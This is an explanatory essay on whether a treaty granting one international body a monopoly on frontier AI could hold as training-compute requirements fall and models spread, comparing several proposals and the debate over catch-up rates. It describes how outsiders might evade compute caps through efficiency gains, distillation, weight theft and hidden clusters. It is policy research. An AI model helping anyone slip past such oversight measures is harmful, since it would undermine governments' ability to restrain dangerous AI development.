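# Could a treaty-based AI monopoly survive efficiency gains and diffusion?

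## What a treaty-based AI monopoly is and how outsiders could catch up

Under a treaty-based AI monopoly, states agree that only one international body, the treaty authority, may develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), while everyone else stays below a limit on the computing power used to train a model. No such monopoly exists, but researchers have drafted several versions since 2023, mostly because they fear that competing companies and governments will build AI that nobody can control. Outsiders are all other developers, meaning non-member states and companies or groups anywhere that evade the treaty.

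The limit restricts computation in order to restrict capability, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Models and methods also spread through open releases, copying, leaks and theft. An outsider could therefore come closer to a dangerous capability every year without breaking the limit.

### Why the proposals limit computing power

Most current AI consists of neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code, is called inference. A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it.

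A model's training compute is the total number of calculations used to train it, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount above which a treaty bans training or requires the authority's permission for it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run uses perhaps 40% of that capacity. At that rate, one H100 would need about 80 years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would need about a month. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than nine months.

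Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than the other two. First, large training runs are detectable, since they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), developers train leading models on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of such chips. Second, chips are physical objects, so a government can deny people access to them. Third, officials can count chips and measure what they do. Fourth, a handful of companies dominate key steps in making chips, such as design, fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the circuits. *Commons-Governed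 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts its discussion of compute from the same four properties.

Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties. People can copy them at almost no cost, and the original owner still has them afterwards. This difference is the reason to control chips, but it also means that much would still leak under a treaty that controlled only chips. Sastry and colleagues themselves call training compute only a high-level proxy for capability, and they expect that regulators will have to change any threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Governments have some experience using such thresholds to require reporting, but not to cap training. A US executive order of October 2023 made companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

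### Two designs for a monopoly, and a ban

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the older and stricter design. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the valuable work that people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and a global moratorium would bar everyone else from training runs larger than a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP.

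Enforcement would start with the cloud companies, which rent computing power to almost all AI developers. Member states would require them to block any training run above the threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would take no new domestic monitoring systems, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs for business reasons. In the longer run, members would also have to register chips and restrict exports of chips, blueprints and manufacturing equipment to states that stay out or cheat. The plan depends on there being few potential cheats. Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, probably about 30, could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model, and they expected that number to grow as chips became cheaper and more powerful. The estimate was a guess about the open chip market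 of 2023, so a treaty signed today would need a new count.

The companion paper *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) adds a lower "danger threshold" beneath the moratorium threshold. Companies could train a model between the two thresholds only if they first gave a regulator positive evidence that it was safe. States that joined would get technical expertise from MAGIC, while those that refused would face export controls on advanced chips and possibly sanctions. Another companion paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), provides draft treaty text that pairs the cap with negotiations over an agency to enforce it.

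Research at MAGIC would be deliberately slow. Its scientists would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to make them interpretable and bounded. They would move on to more capable systems only after proving these safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address political feasibility. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries would first impose national moratoria and then build the treaty on them.

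*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, proposes a looser design called "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat. Its founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could buy in later. Votes would be allocated by equity, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders.

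Members would agree to train models above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval, and under oversight to verify that the new model isn't gaining any meaningful ability to automate AI research. This threshold is a thousand times MAGIC's. The project would also be less exclusive, since a company could in principle get permission to train a very large model of some other kind.

More unusually, Forethought also wants to reward countries that stay out, so that they gain more by keeping to the rules than by racing or stealing. A non-member is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train above the threshold without permission and has not attacked members, by cyber means or otherwise. It then gets a share of the profits, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in products made with AI, and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty.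 Only members can get frontier chips. A country that loses its good standing loses all AI-related trade.

Forethought gives three reasons for seeking "at least a short-term monopoly" on developing AGI. A developer without close rivals could slow down during the most dangerous stretch of progress, when being able to pause for even a few months at a time might be very valuable. It could also put helpful uses of AI ahead of dangerous ones, and more easily keep the weights secure. To get far enough ahead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought describes these ideas as closer to work in progress than its usual output, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

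A third proposal uses similar mechanisms for a different goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a ban on all training above a compute threshold, including by the signatories. It mentions a jointly monitored project only among the conditions under which states might one day lift the restrictions. The ban depends on the same kind of threshold as the other two proposals, along with limits on chips and research, so anything that weakens the threshold also weakens the ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) is less exposed to this problem. It proposes a threshold above which development needs rigorous oversight by a network of institutes that could order a pause. Better algorithms would let some capable models avoid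 that oversight by staying below the threshold, but they would not undermine a monopoly, because the proposal doesn't create one.

### What the drafters expected to go wrong

All of these groups anticipated efficiency gains. Hausenloy and colleagues write that their moratorium works only while computing power "remains a strong proxy for how advanced an AI model is", and that commercial incentives are already pushing developers towards methods that could make it a weaker one. They would lower the threshold over time. Miotti would have MAGIC update its thresholds as new techniques appear. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the 10^27 figure "might vary over time" for the same reason, at the project's discretion. Scher and colleagues go furthest and would prohibit research into such techniques. They argue that capabilities grow from both compute and algorithms, so a treaty that limits only one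 lets progress continue through the other.

Neither monopoly proposal, though, gives a rate at which the threshold should fall, or a floor below which it would become unenforceable. Planning to adjust the threshold helps a lot if small reductions are enough, but little if it has to fall tenfold every couple of years and reaches ordinary computers within a decade or so.

The MAGIC paper also raises the concern that the authority could cause some of the erosion itself. One way to make AI safer is to get the same capability out of a smaller opaque model and surround it with parts that people understand. But a technique that does more with a smaller model is an efficiency gain, and if it got out, outsiders could apply it to their largest models. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with signatories. They also concede that the safer designs they have in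 mind can't compete with opaque models that get more compute. So MAGIC might need a large advantage in compute just to stay level with outsiders who don't care about safety.

### Building a model and copying one

Outsiders can catch up by building a model with less compute, or by copying one that exists. A compute threshold bears only on building.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard image recognition test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The paper divides such gains between two factors. The price and performance of hardware determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields.

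Cheaper chips and better algorithms affect a treaty differently. The treaty's threshold is set in operations, so cheaper chips don't raise the amount of computation an outsider may lawfully use. They do make the rule easier to break, because a forbidden run then fits into a smaller and less expensive cluster of unmonitored compute, meaning hardware that the authority and its members can't see or inspect. Better algorithms let a developer achieve more while fully complying.

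It is unclear how much of today's progress would reach outsiders under a treaty. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading companies had already grown secretive by 2023. OpenAI described the architecture, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. When companies keep new methods secret, the methods spread through leaks, parallel invention and staff who change employers. A treaty authority with most of the best researchers and strict secrecy would slow that spread. But outsiders would have a stronger motive than any company has now to use compute efficiently, because the law would stop them from buying more.

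Some dangerous models may not need much compute. Pilz and colleagues use a figure of about 10^20 FLOP for AlphaFold, a 2020 system that predicts protein shapes. That is a ten-thousandth of MAGIC's threshold, so specialised biological tools of that size would fall outside all of these treaties from the first day.

An outsider can avoid most or all of the cost of training by copying an existing model. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run and modify, or steal weights that the developer meant to keep. It can also query a model through a paid online service and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Running a copied model still takes hardware, but Sastry and colleagues note that a single inference needs far less compute than a training run, and that further training to add or sharpen abilities (post-training)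 has typically cost much less than the original training. An outsider with a modest cluster could therefore use and adapt a model that it could not have trained itself.

Security measures would make copying harder. MAGIC would keep its systems off the internet, compartmentalize its scientists' work and bind them with non-disclosure agreements. Forethought's proposal would encrypt the model weights, if that proves technically feasible, and distribute the parts among the founding members, so that two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use the complete weights. But the proposal would also make copying easier, because access to the project's models is one of its main rewards for countries that comply, and any answer a model gives a customer could be used for distillation.

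Neither design can recall models that are already public. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, respectively. Both estimates exceed the limit that the MAGIC proposal would set for everyone else.

### Two meanings of the monopoly's end

Outsiders might match the authority's best system at the time. Or they might reach a fixed capability that is dangerous in itself, such as the ability to design a new pathogen, while the authority has a much stronger system. Either could count as the end of the monopoly, and the two could happen at very different times.

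Pilz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which helps the developer with the largest budget as much as anyone.

Suppose that everyone has the same methods, that outsiders train right at the threshold T, and that the authority trains with some larger amount A. Better methods multiply the worth of both budgets by the same factor. The ratio of A to T stays where it was, and outsiders never draw level as long as the authority keeps training at that scale with the newest methods. A fixed capability has no such protection. Say it took D FLOP when the authority first achieved it, and the compute needed to repeat it falls by a factor of c each year (this factor is the catch-up progress). Outsiders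 then reach it, without exceeding the threshold, after

t = log(D/T) / log(c) years.

If c = 3, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, a capability that first took 10^27 FLOP falls within a 10^24 FLOP threshold after a little over six years, and within a 10^26 FLOP threshold after about two. Nobody knows D for the capabilities that matter most, and c is disputed, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

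The two dates coincide when the authority stops advancing. MAGIC would stop building new systems whenever it couldn't prove its current ones safe, and Forethought wants a monopoly largely so that the project can pause. During a pause, the authority's best system is a fixed capability, and outsiders catch up to it at the full rate. With c = 3, a tenfold lead in training compute disappears in about two years. Pilz and colleagues observe that something similar happens at a performance ceiling, where further improvement stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that larger budgets hardly improved accuracy.

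How much the fixed capability matters depends on whether stronger AI can protect people against weaker AI. Pilz and colleagues think it may in cybersecurity, where a leading model could find and fix weaknesses before weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one designed.

Forethought's project mainly needs to stay ahead of the best outside project, perhaps only briefly. The interim treaty would run until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first, and leaves later arrangements open. A brief lead might be enough because, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the leading project becomes more powerful relative to the rest of the world the faster progress goes, the longer that progress lasts, and the less it depends on anyone outside the project.

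Rapid progress can also work against the monopoly. Forethought thinks governments are more likely to create such a project if they take seriously the possibility of a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year. If outsiders obtained the same methods at the same time, they could erase a tenfold lead during a pause of about ten weeks. In that scenario, keeping the methods secret matters more than the level of the threshold. A lead alone also wouldn't deliver everything the draft treaty promises, because preventing "destructive or destabilising applications" of AI requires keeping certain capabilities from outsiders altogether.

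MAGIC needs that stronger kind of exclusion from the start. The proposal holds that advanced AI in the wrong hands, or under nobody's control, could be an existential disaster wherever it appears, so outsiders must not reach the dangerous level even if MAGIC is years ahead. The moratorium has no fixed end date because it must last until MAGIC's scientists can show that more capable systems are safe. The MIRI agreement needs the same exclusion, potentially for decades, and it would leave no authority with more advanced AI to fall back on if the limit failed.

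## Measuring how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

How soon outsiders could reach a given capability depends above all on how quickly its training compute requirement falls. Researchers' central estimates of this rate range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because data are scarce and partly because researchers measure different things under the name "algorithmic progress".

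### What the yearly factor describes

Suppose that a capability first takes C0 FLOP, and that the requirement then falls by a factor of r each year (the catch-up factor written as c above). After t years a developer needs

C0 / r^t FLOP.

With r = 3, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. With r = 10, it takes 10^23 FLOP. Some researchers instead give the halving time, which is 12 × log(2) / log(r) months, or about 7.6 months for r = 3 and 3.6 months for r = 10.

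In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI agreement, distinguishes this catch-up progress from frontier progress, which is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods. Frontier progress is hard to observe because one would have to know, for example, how a model built with 2012 methods would have performed if trained with vastly more compute. Measuring catch-up progress requires only models' release dates, test scores and estimates of their training compute.

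The two rates can differ a lot. Catch-up may be faster, because developers can use distillation and know from the first success that the capability is possible. The frontier rate could be faster if extra compute alone brought very little improvement there, since better methods would then save enormous amounts of compute.

The relevant rate for a compute threshold is catch-up, because it determines how soon somebody else can repeat a capability with a training run small enough to be lawful or to hide.

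### Estimates from statistical models

Most estimates of r come from data on existing models. Anson Ho explains why they are so uncertain in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review published by the research organisation Epoch AI in February 2026. Companies often keep secret how much compute they use, and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) soon become too easy to tell new models apart. Ho collected estimates for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and their error bars range from about 1.1x to 300x a year.

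The usual figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and eight co-authors. It studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (summarised in Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). That makes r about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives roughly 2x to 6x a year, from a 2024 study. A later recalculation with updated data did not change the central estimate but widened the interval to 1.5x–64x.

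The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, so it misses all the gains developers have since made from post-training, including reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Ho also concedes that in one of his papers he treated efficiency as growing exponentially with time alone, as if all laboratories had equally good methods at any given moment. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

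Two other figures close to 3x give the old estimate only limited support, because the three numbers are not independent measurements of the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists the old estimate alongside a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and a figure of about 3x by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach's team worked from the falling prices of open-weight models, which reflect the cost of running a model, not training one.

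Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the problem of short-lived benchmarks. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 test scores. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and when the two are equal the model should score 50%. This makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. The paper then relates a model's capability to its training compute F:

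C = k log(F) + b.

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that a developer had trained by the same recipe at different sizes, so that compute accounted for the differences. With k fixed, they could work out b for every other model and see how fast it rose among the most capable ones. If b rises by Δb a year, then

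r = exp(Δb / k).

With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the requirement falls about 6x a year.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models across three generations of Meta's LLaMA. The smaller k is, the less compute contributes, and the more of the observed improvement the formula attributes to better methods. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives about 4x a year and LLaMA 3.1 about 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They also estimated k from every model with a known training compute, and got 2.7x. The 2.7x figure is biased downwards because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the improvement from methods to compute.

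When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the highest b at each date, rather than the most capable ones, the rate rose to about 9x a year, with estimates from 3x to 40x. This variant is closer to what an outsider short of compute would do, which is to look for the most efficient methods available, whether or not the strongest model used them.

All of these versions assume that k is constant over time, so that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), that assumption is wrong, because past gains have mostly favoured large runs.

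### Scher's count of the cheapest models

Researchers can also skip the statistical model and track how the least compute used to reach a fixed level of capability falls over time. Ho and colleagues did this in an appendix and found a median fall of about 10x a year, but their results ranged from 2x to 400x and they considered them quite unreliable. Scher found that judgement odd, since their main estimate depended on even fewer models. In December 2025, he applied the direct method in four steps to models from 2023 to 2025.

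1. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, corrected some entries that he thought were wrong, and kept the models whose compute estimates were rated "Confident" or "Likely". For capability he used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
2. He set a capability level at every fifth point of the index, from 5 to 65.
3. At each level he went through the models that had reached it, in order of release, and kept only the record-setters, meaning those with less training compute than any earlier model at or above that level.
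4. He plotted the logarithm of the record-setters' compute against time and drew the best-fitting straight line. Its slope gives the yearly fall in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Thirty-one models in the sample reached the level of 30 points, the first on 24 December 2024. Five of them set a compute record, the last on 10 September 2025. The line through those five falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 16.6. At that rate, a capability at this level that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP a year later. But the five models span only eight and a half months, in which the line falls about sevenfold, so the yearly figure assumes that the same pace would have continued.

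The other levels that count towards Scher's average gave these results:

| Index level | Period | Record-setters | Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 7 | 1.20 | 16x |
| 10 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | 1.85 | 70x |
| 15 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 6 | 1.04 | 11x |
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 0.93 | 9x |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 2.32 | 210x |
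| 35 | January to September 2025 | 5 | 1.41 | 26x |
| 40 | January to September 2025 | 6 | 1.22 | 16x |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 6 | 4.48 | 30,000x |

The median of Scher's slopes across all levels is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16x. He also calculated a weighted mean, choosing the weights himself. He gave more weight to levels with more record-setting models and none to levels from 50 points upwards, where one or two models had set the record. The weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57x, which he rounded to 60x in his title.

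The higher figure depends heavily on the 45-point level. Without that level, and with the same weights, the mean drops to about 1.39 orders of magnitude, or 25x a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 points, and it used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Scher acknowledges that nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. Excluding Grok 3 still leaves a slope of 3.5 orders of magnitude a year at this level, or more than 3,000x, which is just as hard to believe.

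Such calculations are unreliable over short intervals. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

Scher's result is biased upwards for two reasons. First, the method always picks the model with the lowest compute estimate, so an estimate that is wrongly low can set the trend, while one that is wrongly high usually has no effect. An early version of the analysis gave 200x a year because a few estimates in the database were wrongly low. Second, GPT-4 is the first model in the sample at each of the four lowest capability levels, although weaker models that probably used less compute had very likely reached some of them earlier. The starting compute figure for those levels is therefore too high, which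 makes the later fall look steeper than it was.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, did better on the tests and took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is an elevenfold reduction, equivalent to about 46x a year. The comparison is cleaner than most because both models come from one developer and Scher calculated both compute figures himself. But it is a single pair, which he chose partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

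His own expectation for the following year was lower than his headline: 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, disputed the analysis in the comments below it. He suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were driving the result. In his view, their makers had used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so anyone who matched them later would look remarkably efficient. He would have estimated separate rates for catching up with models like these and with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

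When Scher reran the numbers without the two models, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but still thought this was a large change to have probably come from one model, Grok 3. Shah's distinction would still matter for MAGIC, because outsiders using ordinary methods might match its safer but less efficient designs with far less compute, even in the first year.

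Shah also thought the slopes too unstable for their average to mean much. When Scher used only the most reliable compute estimates, the slopes for different capability levels ranged from 1.15x to about 19,000x a year. When he used all the estimates, including the one for Grok 4, the slope for one level was above 10^16x a year. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number from this method. But most of the slopes were well above the 3x a year he had previously believed, and different ways of filtering the data mostly gave estimates between 10x and 100x.

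Shah also argued that benchmark scores exaggerate the progress. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on well-known tests, and over time the questions leak into the training data. A newer, smaller model may therefore match an older one on the index without being as capable in practice. Scher accepted both as important limitations and had no correction for them. The Epoch AI review treats this as a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry some of the gains over to other tasks.

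The two men disagreed more about reasoning models, which get better results partly by producing much longer answers. This moves some of the compute from training to inference, which a measure of training compute doesn't count. In Scher's own pair of models, Qwen3-30B-A3B needed an eleventh of the older model's training compute but produced about seven times as much text on the index. By his preferred price estimates, running the index cost $38 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and $3.40 for the older model.

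Scher replied that inference is usually cheap compared with what a dangerous actor could spend. He cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. For such a task, the model's ability to do it matters more than the cost of running it. Shah agreed that this would hold if the tasks models can do today were catastrophic, but he thought models were still far from that point. He argued that the cost of inference does matter for the hardest tasks that are useful today. A treaty would strengthen Shah's case, because an outsider with a small hidden cluster would have to both train and run its models on scarce hardware. However, the two Qwen models were also very close in capability before post-training, so longer answers can't explain the whole saving.

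By the end, their views were closer than the opening comments suggest. Shah thought 3x was too low for catch-up. He found the 16x to 26x figures for levels from 30 to 40 points reasonable, or maybe slightly high, as a measure of how fast the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls.

Both also forecast the minimum training compute needed to score 65 on the index one year after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. This Chinese model, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

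| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20x (2x to 200x) |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13x (4x to 63x) |

Shah added that he had partly deferred to Scher's data, and that he expected real catch-up to be slower than catch-up on benchmark scores. The deadline has passed, but there seems to be no published check of either forecast. A fair check would have to use the index as it stood in late 2025, because Scher expected its mix of tests to change, and a score of 65 on a different mix would not be comparable.

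### How much of the gain comes from better data

A rate of 10x or more a year is hard to explain by algorithms alone. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs are not all that different.

Ho thinks better data may account for most of the difference, an argument he takes from the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter and process it heavily, and they add synthetic text that other models generate for the tasks they want a new model to do well. They also spend heavily on this work. One supplier of training data, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Ho uses DistilBERT, an early small language model, to show how much compute better data can save. Its developers trained it to imitate a larger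 model called BERT, and it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

That 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Estimates of r usually count only the final training run, even when the new model learned from a larger one. Outsiders would get this saving only if they could obtain a stronger model or its outputs without having to train the larger model first. How much of r would remain under a treaty therefore depends on what outsiders can copy.

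Ho isn't sure that data can explain all of the progress. Some researchers tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. He thinks that part of it also comes from gains that grow with the size of the training run. But capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which he finds easier to explain by better data.

Post-training adds to these gains, but companies publish too little about it for anyone to estimate a trend. In 2025 Ho and Arden Berg put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but that was a single step, not a yearly rate. Ho's best guess with post-training included is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, though he says he might give different numbers on another day.

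Ho's case for a rate of at least several-fold a year is stronger than his case for any one number, because different methods and individual comparisons both support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates a rate of 2x to 5x a year from that comparison.

Estimates also depend on whose progress researchers count. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They separated field-wide progress from the advantages of particular developers and models. Field-wide progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last of their three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 20 months apart,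 which implies a gain of roughly 3.5x a year.

The most compute-efficient models improved much faster. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15%, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold from January 2023, or at least 6x a year. With smaller developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold, or at least 40x a year. The field as a whole improved at close to the old rate of 3x a year, while the least compute needed for that score fell at nearly the rate of Scher's weighted mean.

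A treaty that must keep a capability from everyone fails if even one outsider achieves it, so the lowest compute anyone has needed matters more than the average. But not every record comes from a method that others could repeat. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, and after allowing for compute and release date, the models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Some of that gap may arise because some models specialise in the kind of question on the test. A score of 15% is also far below the capabilities that a treaty would be meant to contain.

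The rate also depends on the type of task. In *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that the compute needed falls by roughly 2.5x to 3.5x a year for predicting text and for two tests of knowledge, but by more than 10x for mathematics and coding. His overall best guess is about 6.3x. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a similar split across about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the highest score that developers could normally reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, then tested whether this ceiling held for later models. The ceiling barely moved on four of six tasks but kept rising in mathematics.

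The stable ceiling is the best evidence for a low rate, because it means that reaching the same score a year later takes just as much compute. This is hard to reconcile with the larger estimates, though one possible reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues drew their ceiling slightly below the very best results, while Scher's method selects those results. For a treaty, the tasks where the compute requirement falls faster are probably the better guide, because coding is much closer than general knowledge to the cyberattacks and automated AI research that the drafters want to prevent.

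### A low, a middle and a high value

New summaries of the evidence have appeared in the second half of 2026, but apparently no new measurements. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3x to 60x, based on Ho and Scher. In October Tadepalli pooled four older estimates into a rate equivalent to 2.5x a year (range about 1.5x to 7.5x). He wanted to know how fast AI systems get cheaper to run as automated researchers, so he gave half the weight to Gundlach's inference prices. He left out Scher's estimate and the one from the Rosetta Stone paper. His result is therefore less informative about catch-up in training than its recent date might suggest.

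A reasonable low value is r = 3. The 2024 paper and the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured support it, and Tadepalli's pool supports it more loosely. This value describes what an ordinary developer gains from methods the whole field knows. Its main weakness as an estimate of catch-up today is that most of the evidence leaves out either post-training or the most efficient models. Scher and Shah both consider 3 too low.

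The middle value, r = 10, is Ho's best guess with post-training included. The direct count in the Rosetta Stone paper has the same median, and the version that follows the most efficient methods gives 9x. Shah's forecast of 13x is also close, given that he expected it to overstate the real rate.

The high value is r = 20, Scher's own expectation. The rates for most of his capability levels are between 9x and 26x, and excluding the 45-point level lowers his weighted mean to about 25x. A rate of 60x is possible, and the record across all developers in the MMLU-Pro data fell almost that fast, but a rate that high depends on a few extreme results and on low scores.

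| r | Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 12 months | 3.0 years |
| 20 | 2.8 months | 9 months | 2.3 years |

All three values describe an open and competitive field. Between 2012 and 2025, developers could read one another's papers, download one another's models, pay for access to stronger ones, and buy more chips to test an idea. Outsiders under a treaty would lose at least some of that. The low value is therefore the better starting point if the authority keeps its models and methods to itself, and the high value is better if outsiders can keep learning from models stronger than their own. r could be even lower than the low value, because nobody has measured it in a field where large experiments are illegal.

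Uncertainty at the bottom of the range also affects the dates more than uncertainty at the top. The thresholds in the Forethought and MAGIC proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. A fall of that size would take about seven months less if r were 60 instead of 20, but almost four years more if r were 2 instead of 3.

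## How far progress would continue under compute limits and research bans

Outsiders who couldn't buy more chips might progress more slowly than these rates suggest, because a new method may save less on a small training run than on a large one, and because researchers may need large experiments to discover it. A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suggests that a shortage of compute would slow progress a great deal, but a catalogue of past inventions suggests it wouldn't.

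### Testing improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues had estimated statistically. By that estimate, a language model in 2023 needed 22,000 times less compute than one in 2012 for the same performance.

The MIT team began with ablations, swapping one modern component at a time for an older alternative in a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting the model's weights, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a change in how the network rescales its internal numbers reduced it by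 a factor of 1.87. Changing how the learning speed varied during training made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. In a direct comparison, the modern model needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, a leading type of language model before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying all the separate gains together, including the gain from the Transformer design, would predict 21.7 times less.

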